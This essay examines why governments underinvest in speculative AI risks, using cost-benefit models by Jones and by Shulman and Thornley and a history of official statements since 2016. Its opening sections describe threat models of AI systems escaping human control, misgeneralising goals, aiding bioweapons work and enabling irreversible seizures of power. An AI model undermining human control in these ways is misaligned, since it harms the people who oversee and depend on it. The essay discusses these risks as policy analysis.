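# Why governments underinvest in long-term speculative AI risks and what would change that

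## What counts as underinvestment in a speculative AI risk?

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work, including AI research itself. Some researchers think such systems could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, while others find this implausible. Governments have no past case to learn from when deciding what to do about the danger, and some writers think they do far too little. Shulman and Thornley conclude in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States is "seriously underspending" on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. Judging such a claim requires knowing both what a government does and what would be enough, but people who make the claim often don't say what would be enough.

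### The risks at issue

The dangers that matter here are loss of control over advanced AI, mass-casualty weapons built with AI's help, and an irreversible concentration of power.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to cloud computing or a power grid. Someone could create that tendency deliberately, or it could come from training that goes slightly wrong. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat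 in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it hadn't learned what they meant to teach it. Some experts think that a far more capable system with a similar flaw could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. This makes loss of control an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sceptics reply that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

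An AI system could contribute to a mass killing without malfunctioning, by supplying expertise that the attacker lacks. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did better than 94 per cent of experts at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures. That same year, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is hard to say how much this raises the actual danger. An attacker still has to obtain materials and carry out difficult laboratory work, and the law restricts the experiments that would settle the question, so researchers often test people on harmless substitutes such as growing low-risk bacteria.

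One speculative risk is that AI lets someone seize power irreversibly, which could happen even if the technology works exactly as its operators intend. A ruler who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems ran the army, whoever controlled those systems could do without that cooperation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several people who might try, including a foreign enemy, staff at the company that built the systems, and leaders already in office. It also warns that a country or company with a temporary technical lead could turn it into permanent dominance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power is not yet a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether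 the concentration of power would be irreversible.

AI already causes more familiar harms. Criminals use it for fraud and blackmail, biased algorithms treat some groups of people worse than others, and there is some evidence of lost work. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online freelance platform, where writing jobs had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent four months after the release of ChatGPT, although national studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment. These harms can be grave, but because they have happened many times, officials can count the victims and check whether a remedy reduces their number, which they cannot do for a loss of control that has never occurred.

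### Distant and speculative are separate properties

A speculative risk is a possible harm that has never happened, so no one can calculate its probability from past cases. Writers on AI often confuse speculative risks with long-term ones, which are defined by when the harm would occur. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the usual split between near-term and long-term issues conflates four questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. Their best example is a dispute about superhuman AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that it could be an existential threat. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed this by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom had never claimed it would come soon.

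Research on government also often groups distant problems with uncertain ones. *Institutions, climate change* (2019) describes long-term problems as ones that last at least a human generation, involve considerable uncertainty and raise problems of shared benefit. Climate change fits all three criteria, but pensions fit them less well. In 1983 the US Congress raised taxes and cut benefits by more than half a per cent of national income a year through 1989, and official projections then showed the public pension system solvent until 2060, according to Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*. That problem was decades away, but officials could measure it well because most of the future pensioners were already alive and could be counted. An attack with a pathogen designed with AI's help, by contrast, could come next year, and there is no record from which to estimate the odds.

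It matters whether a risk is long-term, speculative or both, because each property calls for its own response. Governments have time to learn about a distant risk, provided that the safeguards don't take just as long to build. They have little time to learn about a speculative risk that is near, and an official who classifies it as "long-term" has misjudged how soon it could arrive.

Forecasters can still estimate risks that have no precedent. Shulman and Thornley point out that no event has yet killed five billion people, their threshold for a global catastrophe, so estimates must rest on near-misses, statistical models and trends in technology. They call their AI estimates the most speculative because, when they wrote, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already existed and human-level AI did not. They also concede that machine-learning researchers in one survey gave implausibly different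 answers when the wording of a question changed slightly.

### What a government would be investing

A policy investment is a policy that imposes costs now for greater social benefits later, a definition that Ogami (2024), in *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism*, takes from the political scientist Alan Jacobs. The obvious form is money, such as grants for research on keeping AI systems under control. But Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, argues that the term covers much more than public funds and extends to the regulation of private conduct. AI requires this broader meaning because some of the most important investments would hardly show in a budget, such as hiring people skilled enough to test a frontier model, or giving a regulator the legal power to demand such a test before a company releases its product. Ministers' attention also counts, because time they spend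 on AI legislation is time they can't spend on other work. Underinvestment therefore means committing less money, staff, law or attention to a risk than some stated standard supports.

Private companies have too little incentive to make these investments themselves, partly because safety from an AI catastrophe is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a reliable method of controlling advanced AI would cost $100 million to develop and would be worth $30 million to each of ten countries. Together they would gain $300 million, but any country that paid alone would lose $70 million, and each does best if another one pays. Companies face the same incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI safety research has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, which gives strong reason to suspect that the market supplies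 too little of it. The paper proposes combining public grants with compulsory insurance, which could push insurers or AI firms into paying for the research jointly.

The value of an investment also depends on when its benefits arrive. Officials apply a discount rate, a percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay, both because money spent today could have earned a return elsewhere and because people prefer to have things sooner. Shulman and Thornley report rates of between 2 and 7 per cent in the guidance and practice of US agencies. At 7 per cent, a benefit of $100 million counts as $51 million today if it arrives in ten years and about $3 million if it arrives in fifty. At 2 per cent, the figures are $82 million and $37 million. The choice of rate can therefore determine whether a project with benefits half a century away seems worth funding, but it matters much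 less for a danger expected within a few years, even a speculative one.

### Three hurdles

Governments may never make even a worthwhile policy investment. In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs (2011) examined why elected governments sometimes accept short-term losses for long-term gains but more often do not. He argued that any such policy must meet three conditions, and tested the argument on the history of pensions in Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

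One hurdle is electoral risk. Voters have little attention to spare for policy, and they are far more likely to notice a tax rise this year than a disaster prevented twenty years from now. Politicians who feel safe in their seats can risk losing a few votes over such a tax, but those in tight races may not dare. Ogami's review found mixed evidence on how strongly voters punish politicians for planning ahead.

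A policy's effects over decades are also hard to predict because they depend on long, complex causal chains, so a government can doubt whether its sacrifice will achieve anything. In Boston's account of the theory, success requires political elites to broadly accept that the policy will bring benefits and that the risk of failure is low.

Jacobs calls the last of the three hurdles institutional capacity. Organised interests such as employers and trade unions look further ahead than the average voter and will in principle accept a cost now to avoid a larger one later, but they would rather someone else bore it. In Britain, where Margaret Thatcher's government held highly centralised power, the 1986 pension reform mostly shifted the burden onto future pensioners, with cuts to the earnings-related pension taking full effect only in 2010. In the United States, where authority over pensions was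 widely dispersed, the reforms of 1977 and 1983 left the bargain between groups mostly intact and imposed large costs immediately. Jacobs explains the difference by arguing that groups agree to invest when institutions make it hard for them to pass the problem on.

Jacobs's theory also applies to AI, but speculative risks are much harder to predict than pension costs. Pension costs are among the most predictable long-term problems, and governments still struggled with them. With a speculative risk, experts disagree about whether the danger exists at all, not just about its size. When politicians don't invest against such a risk, they may have been short-sighted, or they may have looked at the evidence and reasonably declined. So although Jacobs's theory explains why governments fail to invest, it cannot show that they should have made any particular investment.

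### Less than what?

Judging whether a government underinvests in a risk requires a standard. Boston suggests a moral one, under which a government is at fault if it fails to avert a serious, readily foreseeable harm that it could avoid at an affordable price. He admits that this standard is hard to apply, and it is close to useless for a speculative risk because whether the harm is foreseeable is in dispute. Three other standards are more exact.

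The most developed standard for judging underinvestment is governments' own cost-benefit analysis. Officials in many fields value small reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which is about $10 million per life saved in the United States. If a measure lowers the risk of death by one in 100,000 for each of a million people, it can be expected to save ten lives and is worth roughly $100 million. Shulman and Thornley base their verdict on the United States on this method. Its main advantage is that governments already accept it for road safety and pollution, so they don't have to be persuaded of a new moral theory. Its weakness is that it requires estimates of the probability of catastrophe and of how much a given policy would lower it, and neither can be calculated by counting past cases.

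Another possible standard is what citizens want. The official method already draws on this, because agencies derive the value of a statistical life from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs, or from what they say they would give up for safety. But those choices concern familiar dangers, and people may care about the survival of humanity for reasons that a wage premium does not capture. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund projects that mainly protect future generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them. They also think most voters would not support a policy of extreme sacrifice for future people, so preferences also set an upper limit on spending. This standard faces the difficulty Jacobs identified, which is that if voters rarely think about a subject, it is unclear how much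 can be learned from their stated wishes about it.

The remaining test, consistency, compares what a government spends on AI risk with what it spends on other disasters, in proportion to the lives at stake. A large gap needs an explanation, but there may be a good one. Engineers know how to build a flood wall and can use records of past floods to decide how high to make it, while nothing equivalent exists for advanced AI. Similar spending doesn't prove that the amount is right either. Shulman and Thornley believe that the United States also spends too little on preventing pandemics and nuclear war. If they are right, a government could raise its AI spending to the same level and still underinvest in all three. The comparison must also separate prevention (spending before a disaster to avoid or reduce it) from relief (spending afterwards to repair the damage). A country with weak flood defences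 can pay to rebuild houses after a flood, but no relief is possible after human extinction.

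## How much would ordinary cost-benefit analysis have governments spend?

By the method American agencies use to value lives, governments should spend much more than they do on preventing an AI catastrophe, provided the money lowers the risk even slightly. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Shulman and Thornley estimate total spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, and $100 million would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 34 million. Published estimates of the right amount range from about $1 billion a year to more than a tenth of the American economy, mostly because nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk.

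### Turning a risk of death into a sum of money

The US Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012. Agencies infer such figures from how people trade money against small risks. For example, if workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 greater chance of death, the value is $10 million.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to AI and supposes a 1 per cent chance that it kills everyone within the next decade or two. At that probability, avoiding the risk is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces) per person, about $85,000. Jones reckons that avoiding the risk could justify spending 5 to 10 per cent of income every year until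 the danger arrives. The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so a programme that removes only part of it is worth less. The 1 per cent figure is also disputed, and *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such work takes for granted that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people at all.

What people would pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk is also an imperfect guide to what they would pay to avoid a 1 in 100 risk. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk might be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times larger, because each dollar given up hurts more as the person gets poorer. Jones's model, unlike simple multiplication, accounts for this by making each further dollar of lost consumption more painful than the last.

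Jones also compares AI risk with Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, and Americans lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as they cut back on work, travel and shopping to avoid it. If they would pay that much to reduce a 0.3 per cent risk, he suggests, spending a similar sum to reduce a larger risk from AI could be worthwhile.

The comparison is suggestive but has limits, some of which Jones acknowledges. The pandemic was short, while the spending he has in mind would continue for a decade. Nobody established that 4 per cent was the right amount. An earlier paper he wrote with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that society would have paid 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's work, adds that people who stayed at home primarily protected themselves,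 whereas money spent on preventing extinction protects everyone on Earth equally. Covid was also already killing people when Americans changed their behaviour, so their response is much better evidence of what people will give up to escape a danger they can see than of what they would pay to prevent one that has never occurred.

### Consumption against safety

Jones's model turns the problem into a choice by one typical person who stands for the whole of society. This person has an income y, spends x on making AI safer and consumes what is left, c = y − x. At the end of the first period, which lasts perhaps ten years, a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Its probability is δ(x), which falls as spending rises. If it doesn't happen, the person enjoys the rest of a normal life, which has value V. A discount factor β makes that future count for slightly less than the present. The person chooses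 x to make this total as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings. One more dollar spent on safety reduces it by u′(c), the satisfaction from the last dollar consumed. The same dollar lowers the probability of catastrophe by −δ′(x), and so adds −δ′(x) × βV to the expected value of the future. Spending should rise until the two are equal:

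u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Economists call this a first-order condition. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c) × c gives a more useful version, in which s is the share of income spent on safety:

s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones thinks it plausible that this is at least 0.01, which means that 1 per cent more spending would take a risk of 1 per cent down to 0.9999 per cent. The value of life appears in the formula as a multiple of yearly consumption. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. The rough answer is then

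0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

This comes to about $1,000 per American, or $340 billion for the country. Jones wrote in a January 2025 draft that spending at least 1.8 per cent of GDP was "likely optimal", but by March he had softened this to "could be optimal". The caution is sensible because the elasticity is a guess and the spending estimate is proportional to it. If the true elasticity is 0.001, the estimate falls to $34 billion.

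### The calibrated results

To go beyond the rough calculation, Jones needed to model how the risk falls as spending rises. He assumed that some of the risk can never be removed and the rest shrinks exponentially, so each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In his baseline, the risk is 1 per cent, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. In slides from August 2025, Jones described this as cutting the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. The baseline also assumes that any catastrophe comes after ten years, and it gives no weight to future generations.

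With these numbers, the model's best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. The answer moves a good deal when one assumption changes:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
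| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Catastrophe after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the share of it that spending could remove from zero to 100 per cent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in about 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent.

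The abstract of Jones's chapter, published later that year, keeps the Covid comparison, the $10 million value of a life and the main conclusion that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered. Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he could not give an exact figure for the right level of spending but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The article repeats the average of slightly more than 8 per cent and puts the 1 per cent minimum at more than $310 billion a year.

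### When the best policy is to spend nothing

A third of the simulations give zero because the first dollar spent on safety is the most effective one in this model. If that dollar isn't worth spending, no later dollar is. Jones derives a simple test for such cases. Optimal spending is zero if the following product is less than 1:

share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates × years until the danger × value of eliminating the removable risk

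In the baseline, eliminating the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. The product would fall to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1 per cent, or to 0.6 if spending were five times less effective, and in either case the best policy would be to spend nothing. With everything else at baseline, the test gives a threshold risk of about a third of 1 per cent. Optimal spending in the model rises abruptly above that threshold, reaching 8.3 per cent of GDP at a risk of half of 1 per cent.

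However, the test also reveals a problem with the calibrated figures. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP eliminates half of a risk whose removal is worth 0.6 years of GDP. Society therefore pays one year's GDP for a benefit worth 0.3, which is a bad bargain even if the payment is spread over ten years. Multiplying by the ten years in the first period turns 0.3 into 3 only because the model counts the lost consumption as though it lasted for one year, while measuring the value of life in years of consumption. This appears to be an error of units, and it makes safety look about ten times cheaper than it is.

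Arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would reduce the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. By Jones's own opening calculation, even removing the entire risk would be worth only $100,000. If the model included all ten years of spending, optimal spending in its baseline case would be zero. The 8.1 per cent average comes from the same equation, so it must also be much too high.

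Jones's general conclusion is therefore weaker than he presents it, but it is not refuted, because the same arithmetic can be used to work out how effective the spending would have to be. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $3.1 trillion. At $10 million a life and before any discounting, that would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.91 per cent. In his August slides, Jones also called a smaller figure, $100 billion a year, straightforward to justify. Ten years of that would need to lower the risk by about 0.03 points. The rough result of 1.8 per cent also holds if it is read as a single payment of $1,000 per person and not a yearly one.

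### How much safety does a dollar buy?

Economists have estimated the value of a statistical life many times, and researchers have at least been surveyed about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Nobody has comparable evidence on how far spending would lower that probability, so this is the least certain number in the calculation. Jones's rough calculation uses an elasticity of 0.01 for this effect, but his calibrated baseline implies one of about 0.275 at the resulting level of spending. This difference is the main reason his spending figure rose from 1.8 per cent to 15.8 per cent.

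How the effect of spending changes with the amount spent matters as much as the size of the effect. Jones describes effectiveness by asking what a whole year's GDP would achieve, but no country will ever spend that much on the problem. The effect of such a large sum is also a poor guide to the effect of the first few billion dollars, which might pay for obvious measures that no one has yet funded. The early money could also achieve nothing if the problem has no technical solution, or if the developers who most need a safety method don't adopt it.

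Some safety measures would also mean giving up benefits that don't appear in their budgets. Jones treats income as fixed, so his model suits research and monitoring better than a delay in building advanced AI, which would postpone any cures or growth the technology might bring. His slides summarise an earlier paper on that trade-off, which found that if AI raised economic growth to 10 per cent a year, people who care a lot about extra consumption would accept a 33 per cent chance that it killed everyone. More cautious people would accept 2 per cent or less. But if AI also halved death rates from disease, even very cautious people would accept about 25 per cent, since it makes little difference to them whether they die of cancer or because of AI.

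Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study the same choice and find an equally wide range of answers. In one example, AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year and society discounts the future at 3 per cent. With the degree of caution they consider realistic, society should accept at most about a 0.28 per cent chance of immediate extinction. With slightly less caution, the limit is 45 per cent. The limits differ so much because only the lower one assumes a ceiling on how much good extra wealth can do for people. They think there is such a ceiling, and conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. The case for governments to fund safety research is therefore firmer than the case for delay, because funding research doesn't require them to decide how much future abundance is worth.

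### The case from a list of programmes

Shulman and Thornley avoid some of these difficulties by starting with things a government could buy. Their list includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network to search wastewater for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They estimate the whole package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade.

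They then assume the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe, an event that kills at least five billion people, by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. To make this plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours that differ only in the things we are unsure about. For the assumption to hold, the package has to prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand worlds.

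The rest is arithmetic:

- With a world population below nine billion, each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range when they wrote, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
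- If the country pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, a discount rate of 7 per cent reduces this to $646 billion.

The package is worth more than it costs, even though each of these choices counts against it. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate of its effect. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. Their calculation also stays closer than Jones's to the evidence on how people value their lives, because it uses a change of 0.055 points, which is about five times as large as the risks economists usually study, while the change in Jones's is about a hundred times as large.

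The example supports AI spending less than it may seem to, because pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, and AI safety and governance for at most $10 billion. They calculate that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves by making outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19 somewhat rarer, without counting any speculative risk. The AI programme has to be justified separately. At the same cautious values, $10 billion over ten years is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Anyone who thinks the risk is near 1 per cent and that research can help should find that condition easy to meet, but someone who doubts either point can still reject the programme.

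Their assumption about effectiveness is also far more optimistic than Jones's. In Jones's baseline, about $31 trillion buys a reduction of 0.25 points. In theirs, $400 billion buys 0.1 points, so each dollar buys about 30 times as much reduction. Some of the gap is reasonable, because their package covers several dangers and consists of the first and cheapest measures against them. But neither figure is based on a measurement, and differences in this assumption account for most of the disagreement over how many billions to spend.

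### Why not count future generations?

Many people who worry about human extinction are longtermists, who think it especially important that the far future goes well. They often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Counting those lives would make nearly any reduction in the risk worth its price. Shulman and Thornley sympathise with longtermism but think a democratic government cannot base its policy on this argument.

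One reason is that many citizens don't believe it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future people never existed. The other is that the argument would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on the living for tiny reductions in the risk. A government could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions and medical care, and voters would remove any government that tried.

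Cost-benefit analysis doesn't go that far, because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety. American presidents since Ronald Reagan have required agencies to use it for major regulations. It justifies the package even without counting future people. About 80 per cent of the years of American life that the package would save belong to people already alive, and their share of the benefit is worth $517 billion, more than the $400 billion cost.

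Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting this compromise, since the measures that reduce the risk of extinction most would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway. The remaining measures would reduce the risk by less because safeguards overlap. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes, and a 10 per cent chance that an escape leads to extinction, which makes the total risk 1 per cent. Halving either probability removes half a percentage point, but only a quarter of a point if the other has already been halved. Refuges for survivors would not need much money. Shulman and Thornley consider $1.65 billion a year, an average of $5 from each American, enough for extensive ones.

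Cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending even when it leaves out future generations, so voters seem more likely to accept the method than every sum it produces. A package costing $40 billion a year is within the range of ordinary budget disputes, but spending Jones's 15.8 per cent of GDP would be the kind of sacrifice that Shulman and Thornley say no democracy would bear.

### Whose money, and whose lives?

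Jones's figures cover spending by society as a whole, including AI companies, charities and individuals, and don't give the government's share. If developers already pay for some safety work, the government has less to fund. It can also make companies pay, by requiring tests before a product is released or, as Jones suggests, by taxing the specialised chips that AI runs on and using the revenue for safety research. Overall spending could therefore be adequate even with a small public budget, if the law made companies pay for enough safety work.

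Chevalier notes that Jones never says who would do the spending. She suggests that each national government could pay in proportion to its GDP, although every country would be tempted to leave the cost to the others. Shulman and Thornley see an advantage in sharing the cost, because a $1 trillion programme that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail their cost-benefit test for the United States alone but pass for a group of countries that split the bill.

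Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly, but she questions the assumption that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual losses. To see what governments pay in practice, she examined defence against asteroids, which could also cause extinction. She roughly estimates that a decade of American work on finding and deflecting them cost $3 billion and lowered each American's risk of death by about 12 in a million. That comes to around 4,000 lives saved on average, at $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value per life that Jones uses.

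Her estimate relies on several guesses, including that the programme halved the risk. It may mean that Americans care less about extinction than the sum of lives implies, or that the public finds such small probabilities too hard to judge and so doesn't demand more spending. In the second case, asteroid defence is also underfunded and is a poor guide to what AI safety is worth. Even at $0.75 million a life, spending $100 million a year on AI safety would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 2.5 million.

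### Does greater danger weaken the case for prevention?

In Jones's model, a higher risk usually justifies more spending. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the more likely extinction is, the less reason people have to invest in preventing it.

Their argument begins with the reasons people discount the future, one of which is that they may not live to see it. Suppose that each year a person has a probability m of dying from ordinary causes, and humanity has a probability M of going extinct. A selfish person discounts the future for both risks. Someone who cares about descendants can partly disregard m, because children will enjoy what their parents don't live to see. If births exactly replace deaths, m drops out of the calculation altogether, but M still acts as a discount rate because extinction would kill the children too. If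 M is 1 per cent a year, a benefit that arrives in 50 years keeps about 61 per cent of its value. If M is 5 per cent, it keeps 8 per cent.

People who come to believe the hazard is higher should therefore become more impatient and less willing to pay for distant benefits. Growiec and Prettner think this helps explain why societies neglect extinction risks even after acknowledging them. They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the hazard, because people can approve such a measure and lower their estimate of the danger at the same time.

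That exception covers most of what a government would want to fund. The paper works out how the hazard affects discounting, but it contains no choice about how much to spend on lowering the hazard itself. To see when the paradox holds, suppose that a measure cuts the risk by 10 per cent of its current level. What this is worth depends on how long the danger lasts and how long the measure works:

| What the measure does | Gain if the risk is 1% | Gain if the risk is 5% |
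|---|---|---|
| Cuts a one-time risk, after which comes a safe future worth 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cuts a yearly hazard for ever, when each year is worth 1 | about 11.1 | about 2.2 |
| Cuts that yearly hazard for one year only | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When a danger comes only once, as in Jones's model, the same future is at stake whatever the size of the risk, so cutting the risk from 5 per cent to 4.5 per cent saves five times as much as cutting it from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

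If the danger recurs every year forever, a higher annual risk means a shorter expected future. Humanity can expect 99 more years at a risk of 1 per cent a year, but only 19 at 5 per cent. Permanently cutting the risk by a tenth adds about 11 years in the first case and about 2 in the second, which is the clearest form of the paradox. If the cut lasts only one year, it is worth the same in both cases, because at 5 per cent it is five times as likely to prevent extinction that year, but the future it saves is worth only a fifth as much.

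Jones's analysis and the paradox don't contradict each other, since they rest on different assumptions about what happens after the danger. The paradox also doesn't make prevention a bad investment, because a permanent cut is still worth 2.2 years of human existence when the hazard is 5 per cent.

The philosopher David Thorstad made a related argument in *High risk, low reward*, using centuries instead of years. If every century has the same value and carries the same risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. People who believe that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable often also give high estimates of the risk, and Thorstad shows that those estimates weaken the case for their belief. But a tenth of a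 century of human life is still an enormous benefit by the standards of ordinary policy, so his argument doesn't weaken Shulman and Thornley's case.

Thorstad grants that the belief can be defended if humanity is passing through a short "time of perils" and will be much safer afterwards. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent from then on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts for 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably not survive to see the safe period. He doubts that the risk will fall so steeply, because future technologies may be more destructive than present ones. He leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI might itself end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage other risks. For AI, much depends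 on whether developers have to solve the problem of control only once, which would make the danger resemble Jones's one-time risk, or whether every new generation of systems could escape control, which would make it resemble a permanent hazard.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis depends much less on how long the hazard lasts, because the people it counts have limited lives. For someone who would otherwise live exactly 40 more years, permanently cutting the yearly hazard by a tenth adds about 0.64 years of expected life if the hazard is 1 per cent, and about 1.3 years if it is 5 per cent. The gain here rises with the hazard, even though the hazard never ends, because old age already limits how many years the person could lose.

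## What have governments said, done and spent since 2016?

In 2016, American officials regarded superintelligent AI as a worry for later generations. Ten years later, Britain's prime minister wants other governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and a journal of the Chinese Communist Party has warned that AI could threaten human survival. Laws have changed less than official language, and budgets have changed least. For 2026, Congress gave the main American AI testing body up to $10 million.

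### What governments have said

In October 2016 a committee of officials in Barack Obama's administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes its reasoning at length (MIRI is a non-profit that studies AI risk). The committee thought that AI as capable as a person at every kind of task was at least decades away, and that in the near to medium term the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, while paying for some research on longer-term capabilities.

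Part of this was sensible. Officials could not test systems that did not exist, and people who learn to secure today's software may be useful later. But the two sets of policies differ once someone proposes a safeguard that is of little use unless the fears are right, such as a plan for shutting down an AI system that has escaped its developer. The committee also had some reason to doubt that there was plenty of time. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, then only 24 years away.

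Outsiders had already told the White House what it could fund. Nick Bostrom, writing for his institute at Oxford, listed four "shovel ready" research topics, including how to build systems that don't resist human interruption and how to supervise an AI when people can give it little feedback. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested that public money could help researchers start early instead of reacting to serious problems later. Stephen Smith, writing for an association of AI researchers, said most of them doubted the prospect of superintelligence, but he also wanted funding for safety engineering. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, urged officials to avoid alarming language about a risk nobody could quantify. Obama thought it somewhat prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence. He expected that "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do.

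Britain's government sounded more worried in its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021. It said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI, meaning a system with human-level abilities whose goals differ from the ones people intended. But it promised only that officials would work out how to assess the risk and whether the government had enough technical expertise to do it.

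Two years later, after ChatGPT had brought AI to ordinary voters' attention, Britain invited other governments to Bletchley Park. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentionally or not. The declaration was not binding, but that same week Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute to test such models. Canada, Japan, Singapore and others soon set up their own.

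The American and British governments changed their tone on AI safety in 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. In June the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

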